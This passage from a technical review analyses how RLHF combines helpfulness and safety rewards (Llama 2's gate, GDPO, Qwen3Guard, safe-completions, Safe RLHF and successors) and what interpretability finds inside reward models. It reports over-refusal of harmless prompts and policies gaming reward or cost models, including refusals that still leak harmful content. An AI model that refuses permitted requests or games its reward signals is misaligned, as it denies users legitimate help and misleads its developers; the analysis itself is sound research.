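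Isolating the contribution of the gated reward would require a second model with the same history, trained with PPO on a sum or on helpfulness alone. Touvron and colleagues report no such comparison. Their closest comparison is between two intermediate models, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one without. The adversarial prompts raised scores on the safety test set and left helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set about the same, as one would expect if the two kinds of prompt trained mostly separate behaviour. This comparison provides little evidence about helpfulness on the adversarial prompts themselves, where the gate gives helpfulness no weight.

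Touvron and colleagues' evidence on false refusals is also indirect. They trained six models with between 0% and 100% of the available safety data, holding the helpfulness data fixed. As the share of safety data rose, false refusals on the helpfulness test set went from 0.006% to 0.05% (from one refusal to eight). On 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate went from 15% to 27%. They describe this as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but the recipe they refer to is for supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore shows the effect of adding safety data, and the gate may not have been involved.

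The printed examples suggest that a gate would encourage or discourage such needless refusals depending on whether a word filter had tagged the prompt. Asked what the dessert "sex in a pan" tastes like, the model trained without safety data described a spicy Thai dish, and its answer scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with pans, and its answer scored 0.92 and 0.07. With a tag, the gated reward would have been 2.3 logits higher for the warning. Without one, it would have been about 1.1 logits higher for the wrong description of the dessert.

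### Making one reward depend on another

Later gates often use only the response's scores, without a prompt tag. Liu, Dong and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, describe a conditioned reward, which counts only if another reward reaches a threshold. In one version of their mathematics experiments, a response earned the point for staying under 4,000 tokens only if its answer was also correct.

| Answer | Plain sum | With the length reward conditioned |
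|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

The plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one, so a policy can collect the easy length reward without solving anything. Making the length reward conditional on correctness ensures that the correct answer scores higher. The correctness score always counts under this method, whereas Llama 2's gate replaces one score with the other.

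Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. "Too long" is the share of answers over the limit.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy, plain length reward | Accuracy, conditioned | Too long, plain | Too long, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| AIME, GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC, GRPO | 83.8% | 82.9% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
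| AMC, GDPO | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

With GDPO, conditioning improved accuracy on three of the five benchmarks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on the other. With GRPO, conditioning improved accuracy only on AIME and lowered it on three benchmarks. The model most needed the extra length on AIME, since 86% of its answers there had been too long before training.

Conditioning the length reward on correctness also made its weight more useful for tuning. Modest cuts to the weight on the plain length reward had little effect, but lowering the weight on the conditioned reward steadily increased the share of long answers. This may matter more than the gain in accuracy to a developer who wants to adjust the balance between two components.

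Gating also means that if the policy gets every answer to a problem wrong, the length reward is zero for all of them and contributes no gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training agents, reports that making rewards for good working habits depend on correct answers stopped a model from raising its reward by getting worse at the task. This worked because the correctness measure gave partial credit, so a fair share of attempts could still earn the habit rewards. On a task where nearly every attempt scores zero, the policy would learn almost nothing about the habits.

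The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies a gate to safety and helpfulness. Qwen3Guard is a model that classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial and also detects refusals. Its developers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with this reward:

- for an unsafe response, the helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower
- for a refusal, the helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower
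- for any other response, the helpfulness score

Under this rule, an unsafe response normally scores below a refusal, which avoids the reversal in Llama 2's gate. But nearly all unsafe responses get the same −10, so the reward rarely distinguishes a slightly unsafe response from a disastrous one. Training on this reward therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to learn the classifier's threshold, but little to learn how far past it a response goes.

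The developers also trained a version that earned 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. They tested both on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, using two other models to judge safety. These are the results without step-by-step thinking:

| Training | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
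| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Gated reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

This comes close to the earlier test for inheritance, which compares training with and without a component. The helpfulness score and the penalty on refusals together account for the difference between refusing nearly everything and refusing about one prompt in twenty, but it isn't possible to tell which had the larger effect. The drop in safety depends heavily on the judge. It is about 2 percentage points as judged by WildGuard and 13 as judged by Qwen3-235B.

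### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completions, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, use a softer gate. On safety-related prompts, Yuan and colleagues use the product of helpfulness (h) and safety (s) mentioned earlier:

r = h · s

A response that fully follows OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. The helpfulness score is high if a response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. A good refusal can therefore earn a high reward. Under Llama 2's gate, this is harder if the prompt has no tag.

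The conditioned length reward is also a product, because when both rewards are either 0 or 1, "short and correct" equals short × correct. OpenAI's version replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one by multiplying helpfulness by a safety score, s. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward when s is 1, 0.04 when s is 0.4, and nothing when s is 0. Likewise, improving safety adds little to the reward of an unhelpful response.

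The policy gradient of a product does not split into one part per component, as the gradient of a sum does. Let h̄ and s̄ be the average scores for a prompt, and let δh and δs be a response's differences from those averages. Then:

h · s = h̄ · s̄ + s̄ · δh + h̄ · δs + δh · δs

The first term is the same for every response, so it has no effect on the gradient. The second gives the helpfulness gradient scaled by average safety, and the third gives the safety gradient scaled by average helpfulness. On a prompt where the policy's responses are mostly unsafe, s̄ is low, so the helpfulness gradient shrinks. The last term depends on both differences, so it can't be attributed to either component alone.

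That last term can determine whether training makes a response more or less likely. The four pyrotechnics responses have products of 0.09, 0.28, 0.60 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.27. The partial answer, with some figures and a warning, is 0.01 above that mean, so training makes it slightly more likely. Its helpfulness contributes +0.08, its safety −0.13, and the joint term +0.06, measured from that term's own average. Under the sum, the same response was below average and tied with the bare refusal.

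With β = 0.3 and the reference probabilities used earlier, the ideal policies compare as follows:

| Response | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculations | 16% | 18% |
| Some of the figures, with warnings | 17% | 26% |
| Safety standards and general guidance | 61% | 51% |
| Bare refusal | 6% | 5% |

Part of the difference arises because products stay between 0 and 1 while sums can reach 2, so the same β holds the policy closer to the reference with a product. The ideal policy for the product is also no longer a helpfulness policy multiplied by a safety policy. Multiplying doesn't make the components recoverable either, since a response with h = 0.7 and s = 0.4 earns 0.28, the same as one with h = 0.4 and s = 0.7.

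OpenAI tested safe-completions on a controlled pair of models, similar to its o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other respects too. OpenAI confirms in the GPT-5 system card that the released models used safe-completions.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, an automatic grader rated the controlled safe-completion model safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly benign or malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe responses were more helpful by an average of more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

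Reviewers from outside OpenAI also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not know which model had written each response and did not have OpenAI's policy to refer to.

| Model | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, trained on refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

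Unsafe answers also became less serious, which is consistent with a reward that falls as severity rises. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The controlled pair showed the same shift towards milder failures, so GPT-5's greater ability can't be the whole explanation.

These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion models had also learned from examples of direct answers, limited answers and refusals with alternatives. The automatic grader's scale gives a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score and a useful alternative a higher one, so it favours the behaviour that the new training taught. A direct test of multiplication would keep the examples and both reward models fixed and change only how the scores are combined. Liang and colleagues'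 comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model came close to this, and multiplying did about as well as adding.

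## The changing weight on safety in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and adjusts the weight on safety during training to meet it, whereas a plain sum uses a weight chosen in advance and a gate like Llama 2's uses a fixed rule for which score counts. The policy in Safe RLHF therefore learns from a different mixture of helpfulness and safety at each step, and it may or may not keep anything it learned from earlier mixtures.

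### Scoring harm on a scale with a zero

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), crowdworkers judged responses in two stages. They first labelled each response safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to someone who wants to become a serial killer could therefore rank above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness.

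The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives each response a harmfulness score C. Let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. For a pair of responses, the cost model's loss is:

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same function that turns a gap between two reward scores into a probability. The first term pushes the more harmful response's score above the less harmful one's. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

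An ordinary reward model's scores are only relative, so they give no natural place to set a limit, but the safety labels do. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) also trained a cost model on the rankings alone, and it predicted the safety labels correctly only 55.4% of the time. The first cost model trained with labels was correct 95.6% of the time, and the later ones about 85%.

Ideally, every response would cost zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average:

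maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to J_C ≤ 0, where J_C = E[C(x, y)] − limit

R is the reward model's score. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Because the limit applies to the average, safe responses can offset dangerous ones. For example, if nine responses have a cost of −5 each and a tenth has a cost of +20, the average is −2.5, which meets the first-round limit.

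### How the weight moves

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, acts as a price on harm. Training alternates between two updates: the policy moves to raise E[R] − λ · J_C, and then λ rises if the average cost is above its limit or falls if it is below. The policy's loss is:

loss = (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ)

L_R and L_C are PPO losses computed from reward and cost, and the minus sign makes costly responses less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so raising λ shifts weight from helpfulness to safety.

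The strength of the KL penalty stays constant as λ changes. Dai and colleagues apply the penalty at strength β in both the reward and the cost, so its total strength is (β + λβ)/(1 + λ) = β. The 2023 version applied it at β/2 in each, for a total of β/2.

The multiplier follows this rule, where α is its learning rate and a moving average of recent costs supplies J_C:

ln λ_next = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

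In the second and third rounds, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is +2, which is 5 above the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.2, so λ becomes 1.22 and cost's share of the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the average cost is instead −8, which is 5 below the limit, λ becomes 0.82 and the share drops to 0.45.

Because of the extra λ on the right-hand side, λ speeds up as it rises and slows down as it falls. The table shows how λ changes if J_C stays constant.

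| Updates | J_C stays at +5 | J_C stays at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 6.26 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 0.44 |

In a real run, a rising λ should bring the cost down, and λ should then stop rising. Still, the rule raises λ far faster when there is too much harm than it lowers λ when there is too little. In the right-hand column, λ never reaches zero, and after 100 updates it is still about 0.05.

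A more common rule adds a multiple of J_C to λ itself and keeps λ from falling below zero. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that methods of this kind are sensitive to their settings. A large starting value or learning rate for λ can leave the agent with little reward, and a small one can let it break the constraint.

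### Two advantages or one

Safe RLHF, as its equations are written, is a partial exception to the sceptic's argument that training merges the components into one advantage before they can affect the policy. It estimates separate advantages for reward, A_R, and cost, A_C, and gives each its own clipped loss. On the first step after sampling, when clipping has no effect, the two losses together give exactly the gradient of a single loss with the advantage (A_R − λ · A_C)/(1 + λ). On later steps with the same responses, clipping the two losses separately can give a different gradient from merging the advantages first.

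Suppose λ is 1 and a token has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +1.5. The clipping limit is 0.1, as in Safe RLHF, and earlier steps have lowered the token's probability by 15%.

| Method | Net advantage acting on the token |
|---|---|
| Merge the advantages, then clip | 0 |
| Clip each loss separately, as PPO normally would | +0.5 |
| Clip each loss separately, using the printed formula | −0.25 |

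Merging reward and cost gives (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, and clipping then blocks any further fall in probability. If PPO's usual clipping applies to each loss separately, it blocks only the push from cost, so the push from reward raises the probability again. The printed formula gives a third result because it treats cost exactly like reward, although training should lower cost and raise reward, so clipping never limits a push towards lower cost. This may just be a notation error.

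Related implementations combine reward and cost before computing the policy loss. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives a loss built on the single advantage (A_R − λ · A_C)/(1 + λ), and OmniSafe's developers include several of the people who developed Safe RLHF. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another library, does the same in two lines of code. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses Safe RLHF's reward and cost models and combines their outputs even earlier, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward before a single PPO update. The sceptic's premise is true of all three. The printed equations alone don't show whether the original Safe RLHF runs also combined the two before computing the loss.

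The order matters little because it affects only tokens whose probability has moved by more than a tenth since sampling, and every version makes a single change to one set of parameters. Separate losses are therefore little reason to expect the trained network to have separate parts.

### What λ can teach the policy

All prompts share one λ, which the policy never receives as an input. At each step, the policy trains on a weighted sum. If λ stayed fixed, the ideal policy would be a weighted geometric mean of the helpfulness-only and safety-only policies, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). Changing λ moves the ideal policy between these two.

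The earlier example with equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts shows where λ settles. Complying still earns 1 for helpfulness, but let complying with a harmful request now cost +1 and every other response cost −1. The ideal policies are:

| λ | Complies with harmless prompts | Complies with harmful prompts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | −0.27 |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | −0.62 |
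| 1.6 | 60% | 30% | −0.70 |
| 4 | 55% | 20% | −0.80 |

With a limit of −0.7, λ settles at 1.6. If λ drops lower, the policy becomes too harmful and λ rises again, so the pressure for safety fades only to the level that the limit requires. Compliance with harmless prompts also drops, from 73% to 60%, even though both answers to a harmless prompt have the same cost. This happens because the higher λ reduces the weight on helpfulness, so the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

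With a limit of 0, the policy meets the constraint even when λ is zero, because the harmless prompts pull the average cost down. The constraint is then slack (it doesn't affect which policy is best), and λ keeps falling. The ideal policy ends up complying with 73% of harmful requests, as if it had never trained on cost. In the design with a separate parameter θ1 for harm, θ1 returns to zero, so nothing of the cost component remains.

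A real policy may keep its safe behaviour for much longer, because unlearning it is slow. In this example, the gradient on the log-odds of complying is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of complying. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%, so if a period of high λ pushed harmful compliance down to 1%, its log-odds would at first recover about 25 times more slowly than from 50%. A language model also has to produce a harmful response before the reward model can reward that response for being helpful, and Safe RLHF sampled only two responses per prompt.

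Training can easily stop before the old behaviour returns. Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from a run and kept one that seemed well trained but not over-optimised, so it wasn't necessarily close to the policy that training was heading for.

Earlier values of λ can also have a lasting effect on the policy, because each round used the previous round's policy as its reference. Suppose the first round in the example ends with λ at 1.6, and λ then stays at zero throughout the second. The second round adds 1 to the log-odds of complying on both kinds of prompt. The policy then complies with 80% of harmless requests and 54% of harmful ones, and the gap in log-odds is the same as after the first round. Closing that gap would now incur a KL penalty, because the gap is part of the reference policy.

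However, nobody could work out the history of λ from this trace, because a single round with λ at 0.44 and β at 0.5 would produce exactly the same policy.

Dai and colleagues made two changes that should have kept the constraint from becoming slack. They tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round. Before each later round, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded, which would tend to raise the average cost and therefore λ.

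### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses harmful on a set of prompts that mostly concerned safety. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, that share fell to 2.45%. The third-round model also improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as measured by Elo scores (the rating system used in chess) calculated from direct comparisons.

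| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

By the human ratings, the final model should beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the changing weight, because each round also had new prompts, new comparisons and newly trained reward and cost models. The comparison with fixed weights is a better test. These models were trained on the reward R − ν · C, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared each one with Alpaca. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

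This result is somewhat surprising, because if λ settles at some value, training with that value fixed from the start has the same ideal policy. Safe RLHF's advantage must then come from finding a good weight, from how the weight changed during training, or from some other difference between the runs.

There may well have been such a difference, because Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ and the fixed-weight formula does not. With the same KL penalty, a weight of 2 would triple the size of the reward relative to the penalty, and a weight of 100 would make it about 100 times larger. The policies with high fixed weights may have done badly partly because they drifted too far from the reference. A fairer test would divide these rewards in the same way and try more weights between 0.5 and 5.

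Dai and colleagues also plot λ and the average cost over roughly 300 steps of the first round. They report that λ is smaller once the policy meets the cost limit, and they credit this decrease with preventing excessive caution. They make a similar point about the third round, when the policy was already safe enough and training mostly kept it that way while improving helpfulness. λ changes as the rule intends, but these results don't show that a fixed weight would have done worse.

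The evidence for separate annotation is stronger. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers also fell from at least 90% to below 80%. A policy trained with PPO on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF.

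These crowdworkers evidently weighed harm less heavily or less consistently in their overall preferences than Safe RLHF did, so those preferences didn't match the sum of two separate scores. In principle, a single rating can equal that sum, and it would then train the same policy.

### Refusals that still contain harmful content

When Dai and colleagues attacked their own models, they found one type of failure in which the model declined a harmful request but included harmful information anyway, or gave the information first and then condemned it. They call this an intermediate state that arises while training improves helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time.

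A weighted sum can favour such a response. These invented scores show the combined reward, (R − λC)/(1 + λ), at three values of λ:

| Response | R | C | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 5 | 2.27 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Refusal with harmful content | 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Clean refusal | −2 | −5 | −1.36 | 0.33 | 1.50 |

The mixed response scores highest when λ is between 0.25 and 0.67. Below that range the full answer scores highest, and above it the clean refusal does. A run in which λ rose through this range would pass through a stage of mixed responses, as the phrase "intermediate state" suggests.

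Going from the clean refusal to the full answer adds 5 to the reward and 10 to the cost. The mixed response gets 80% of the extra reward and 60% of the extra cost, and it can score highest only because its share of the reward is larger. If its reward were below 1, it wouldn't score highest at any λ. One reason real mixed responses occur may be that the cost model assigns too low a cost to responses that sound like refusals, and the policy has learned to exploit that.

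Alternatively, the policy may have one pattern of response for declining and another for supplying what the user wants, and the two may switch on at different points in the same text. That would suggest two feature-conditioned sub-policies that training hasn't yet coordinated. If the cost model is causing the mixed responses, it should give them suspiciously low costs. If the policy is causing them, the cost model should already rate them as harmful, and more training should remove them without any change to the scores. The printed examples from the third round are clean refusals, but Dai and colleagues had retrained the cost model by then, so these examples don't show which explanation is right.

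Mixed responses also complicate the tests for inheritance. A test that counts phrases such as "I cannot help with that" would classify a policy as reliably refusing even if it gives the information in the next sentence. A proper test has to check whether the response contains anything harmful.

### Instability, fixed penalties and later methods

Later work has kept a cap on harm but has often tried to limit the growth of λ or do without it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that read images as well as text. They found training highly unstable and had trouble telling whether a failure came from the data, the settings or the constrained method itself. They added a "budget bound" to stabilize training, and report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* puts a fixed ceiling on the multiplier,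 which would prevent the runaway growth seen in the left-hand column of the earlier table.

One problem is that λ and the policy keep adjusting in response to each other. The policy may become safe while λ is still high, then become overcautious, and then swing back after λ has fallen. Guarantees for such methods often concern the average over a whole run, but *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the model from the end of training. If λ and the policy are still oscillating at that point, how much safety the policy has inherited depends on when training stopped. The paper proposes making both updates "optimistic", which in methods of this kind means anticipating the next gradient from the most recent ones.

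Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(J_C, 0)

The safety gradient now has full strength when the average cost is above the limit and is zero when the average cost is below it. A sum with a fixed weight would instead push for safety all the time. If λ is large enough, the ideal policy's average cost is exactly at the limit, as it is under Safe RLHF. The safety gradient would switch on and off there, and its average strength over many steps would have the same effect as Safe RLHF's multiplier.

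Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds its limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. Their proof assumes that the best safe policy has an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, λ must be twice as large for the proof to work. They criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, but acknowledge that their own training objective also limits an average.

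The experiment with different penalties is hard to interpret. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) remained unsafe. When λ was fixed at 30, every response was safe, but many became much less helpful. The second λ was both fixed and at least three times as large, so either difference could explain the result. The loss of helpfulness is also odd in theory, because the penalty vanishes once the average is within its limit. Large updates may have moved the policy much further than the limit required.

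In the main comparison, people judged the new method's responses more harmless than those of Safe RLHF 59% of the time and more helpful 54% of the time, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new method gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, as scored by the new method's own cost model. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

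They make two objections to Safe RLHF's cost model. The first is that it reacts to keywords. In their examples, it rated a safe refusal as harmful when the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". If that is typical, a policy trained against the cost model would learn partly to avoid certain words. It would then have inherited the cost component in the tracking sense without becoming much safer. This reaction to keywords, if typical, would also count against the idea that mixed responses got low costs by sounding like refusals.

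Safe RLHF's cost model reportedly classified only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, while experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. An error this large is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues measured, or with a policy trained to keep its average score from this kind of model below a limit. Differences in the prompts, the threshold or the version of the model may explain it.

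The other objection is that the rankings outweigh the safety labels. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues calculate that this can push a safe response's cost above zero. But the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes two label terms for every comparison, so the labels gain influence as fast as the rankings do. In Pandit and colleagues' example, the safest response has a cost of −0.9, and even with one label term per comparison, the slightly less safe response has a cost of −0.45, which is correctly below zero.

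Other methods change what the limit applies to. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires high confidence that the constraint holds and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. A developer could remove this safety component without changing the model, because the policy hasn't inherited it.

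## What has been found inside trained reward models and policies

A policy with two parameters can store helpfulness and safety separately or merge them into a total. The reward alone doesn't determine which happens in a network with billions of parameters, so researchers have to look inside trained models. Some have examined reward models that learned one or both objectives, and others policies that refuse harmful requests. Almost none of this work varies how the developer combines the helpfulness and safety scores.

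### Helpful and harmless neurons in reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. They started from six pretrained models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each one they trained a helpful model on the helpfulness comparisons, a harmless model on the harmlessness comparisons and a mixed model on both, using three random seeds for each.

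The specialised models show the same conflict that Bai and colleagues measured. On 100 dangerous requests where a refusal is the better response, the harmless models preferred the refusal 96% of the time, the mixed models 42% and the helpful models 0.2%. Mixing also reduced accuracy somewhat on held-out comparisons, though less for the largest SmolLM2 model. The smallest SmolLM2 model scored 64% when mixed and about 70% when specialised, while the largest scored 73% when mixed and 74% or 75% when specialised. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend with size.

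A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given text. Tanwar and Atanasova chose the neurons for each objective by averaging every neuron's activation over that objective's data and taking the top 10%. They removed a neuron by setting its activation to zero while the model scored responses, and patched it by replacing its activation with that of the same neuron in another reward model. Patching makes sense because the helpful, harmless and mixed models in each set were trained from the same pretrained network, so their neurons should still roughly correspond.

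They first removed each specialised model's own neurons, and concluded that these neurons promote that model's objective and often suppress the other. The table gives the results on XSTest, which contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Reward model | Better response | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Refusal | 98.7% | 71.2% |
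| Harmless | Answer | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpful | Refusal | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Helpful | Answer | 91.4% | 70.1% |

Every figure moved towards 50%, the score for guessing. Accuracy on nearly all the other tasks also moved towards the guessing level, and the models' scores for good and bad responses clustered closer to zero. Most of these results fit a simpler explanation, that removing very active neurons weakens whatever ranking the model has. A harmless model that ranks answers backwards on harmless requests will then improve on them, even if none of its neurons specifically suppresses helpfulness. Removing random neurons had less effect, so the chosen ones matter, but that doesn't show that each set serves one objective. In GPT-2 Large, removing the chosen neurons also had little effect.

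The helpful and harmless models' sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share two-thirds of their members. When Tanwar and Atanasova drew random neurons in the same proportions from each layer, the overlap was 30%. Two random tenths of a network would overlap by about 5% if drawn evenly from all layers, so the 30% implies that both sets are concentrated in the same layers. Some of the overlap above 30% may come from neurons that respond strongly to any conversation, because average activation doesn't show what is distinctive about either dataset.

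The mixed models provide the closest test of whether the two objectives occupy separate parts.

| Neurons removed from the mixed models | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Chosen only for harmlessness | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Chosen only for helpfulness | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

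The shared set is about twice as large as either of the others, so removing it should do more damage, though probably not eight times as much. The third row matters more for inheritance, because removing the neurons chosen only for harmlessness lowered accuracy on both the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks by about a point. If those neurons were a separable mechanism, removing them should have lowered accuracy only on the harmlessness tasks.

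The shared neurons might do a job that both objectives need, such as recognising an insult. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova patched the shared neurons of a mixed model with activations from the helpful model, and separately with activations from the harmless model. They scored each task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.500, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. If every patch had some effect, the two patches moved accuracy in opposite directions on three-quarters of these tasks. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.039, compared with +0.088 for random neurons, so there was almost no consistent opposition. The evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons therefore comes from eight harmlessness tasks, several of which test much the same thing.

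These results are evidence against separability at the level of single neurons, but two kinds of information can share neurons and still be separable as different patterns across them. The results also concern reward models, which only score finished responses, whereas a policy has to write responses and learns from the scores alone. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train any policies against their reward models.

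Their mixed model also differs from the reward models in most of the systems considered so far. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, so the safety and helpfulness scores came from networks that shared no neurons, and ArmoRM has a labelled output for each quality. The policy, however, is a single network trained on both scores. The experiment shows that a small network trained on both objectives can entangle them, but a policy trained on two separate scores might not entangle them in the same way.

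### Looking for the reward inside a policy

Early work on policies looked for traces of the training feedback. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers that could tell favoured from disfavoured text almost perfectly, but a second experiment with finer-grained feedback was much less successful. In that experiment, they used PPO to train three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a reward based on a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then tried to predict each word's rating from the policy's internal activity.

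The rank correlation between predicted and true ratings ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement, and only one of the three values was statistically distinguishable from zero. The predictions had the right sign 76% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the word was positive or negative. In one model, the predicted rating was 1.0 for "great" (true rating 3.1) and −0.8 for "precious" (true rating 2.7).

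The policies may never have learned the finer ratings. Errors were larger for words that the policy seldom wrote, which fits this explanation. But a simple predictor that reads only five layers could also have missed the information. Predicting a reward from a policy's activity doesn't show that the policy uses that information, so Marks and colleagues also switched off internal features that GPT-4 had linked to the task. Average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model, fell slightly in another and didn't change in the third. Each policy had learned from a single reward or preference label, so these experiments couldn't show whether a policy keeps two reward components separate.

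### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Later studies mostly look for directions in a network's activity. A layer's activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for harmful prompts lie, on average, to one side of those for harmless prompts, the line from the harmless average to the harmful one is a direction. A prompt's position along that line indicates how harmful the network represents it as being. Researchers can also push the network's activity along the direction, which is called steering, and see how its behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

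That finding left open whether the direction represents harm or only refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. It used four kinds of instruction: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it accepted, and two kinds of mistake, which were harmful ones it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

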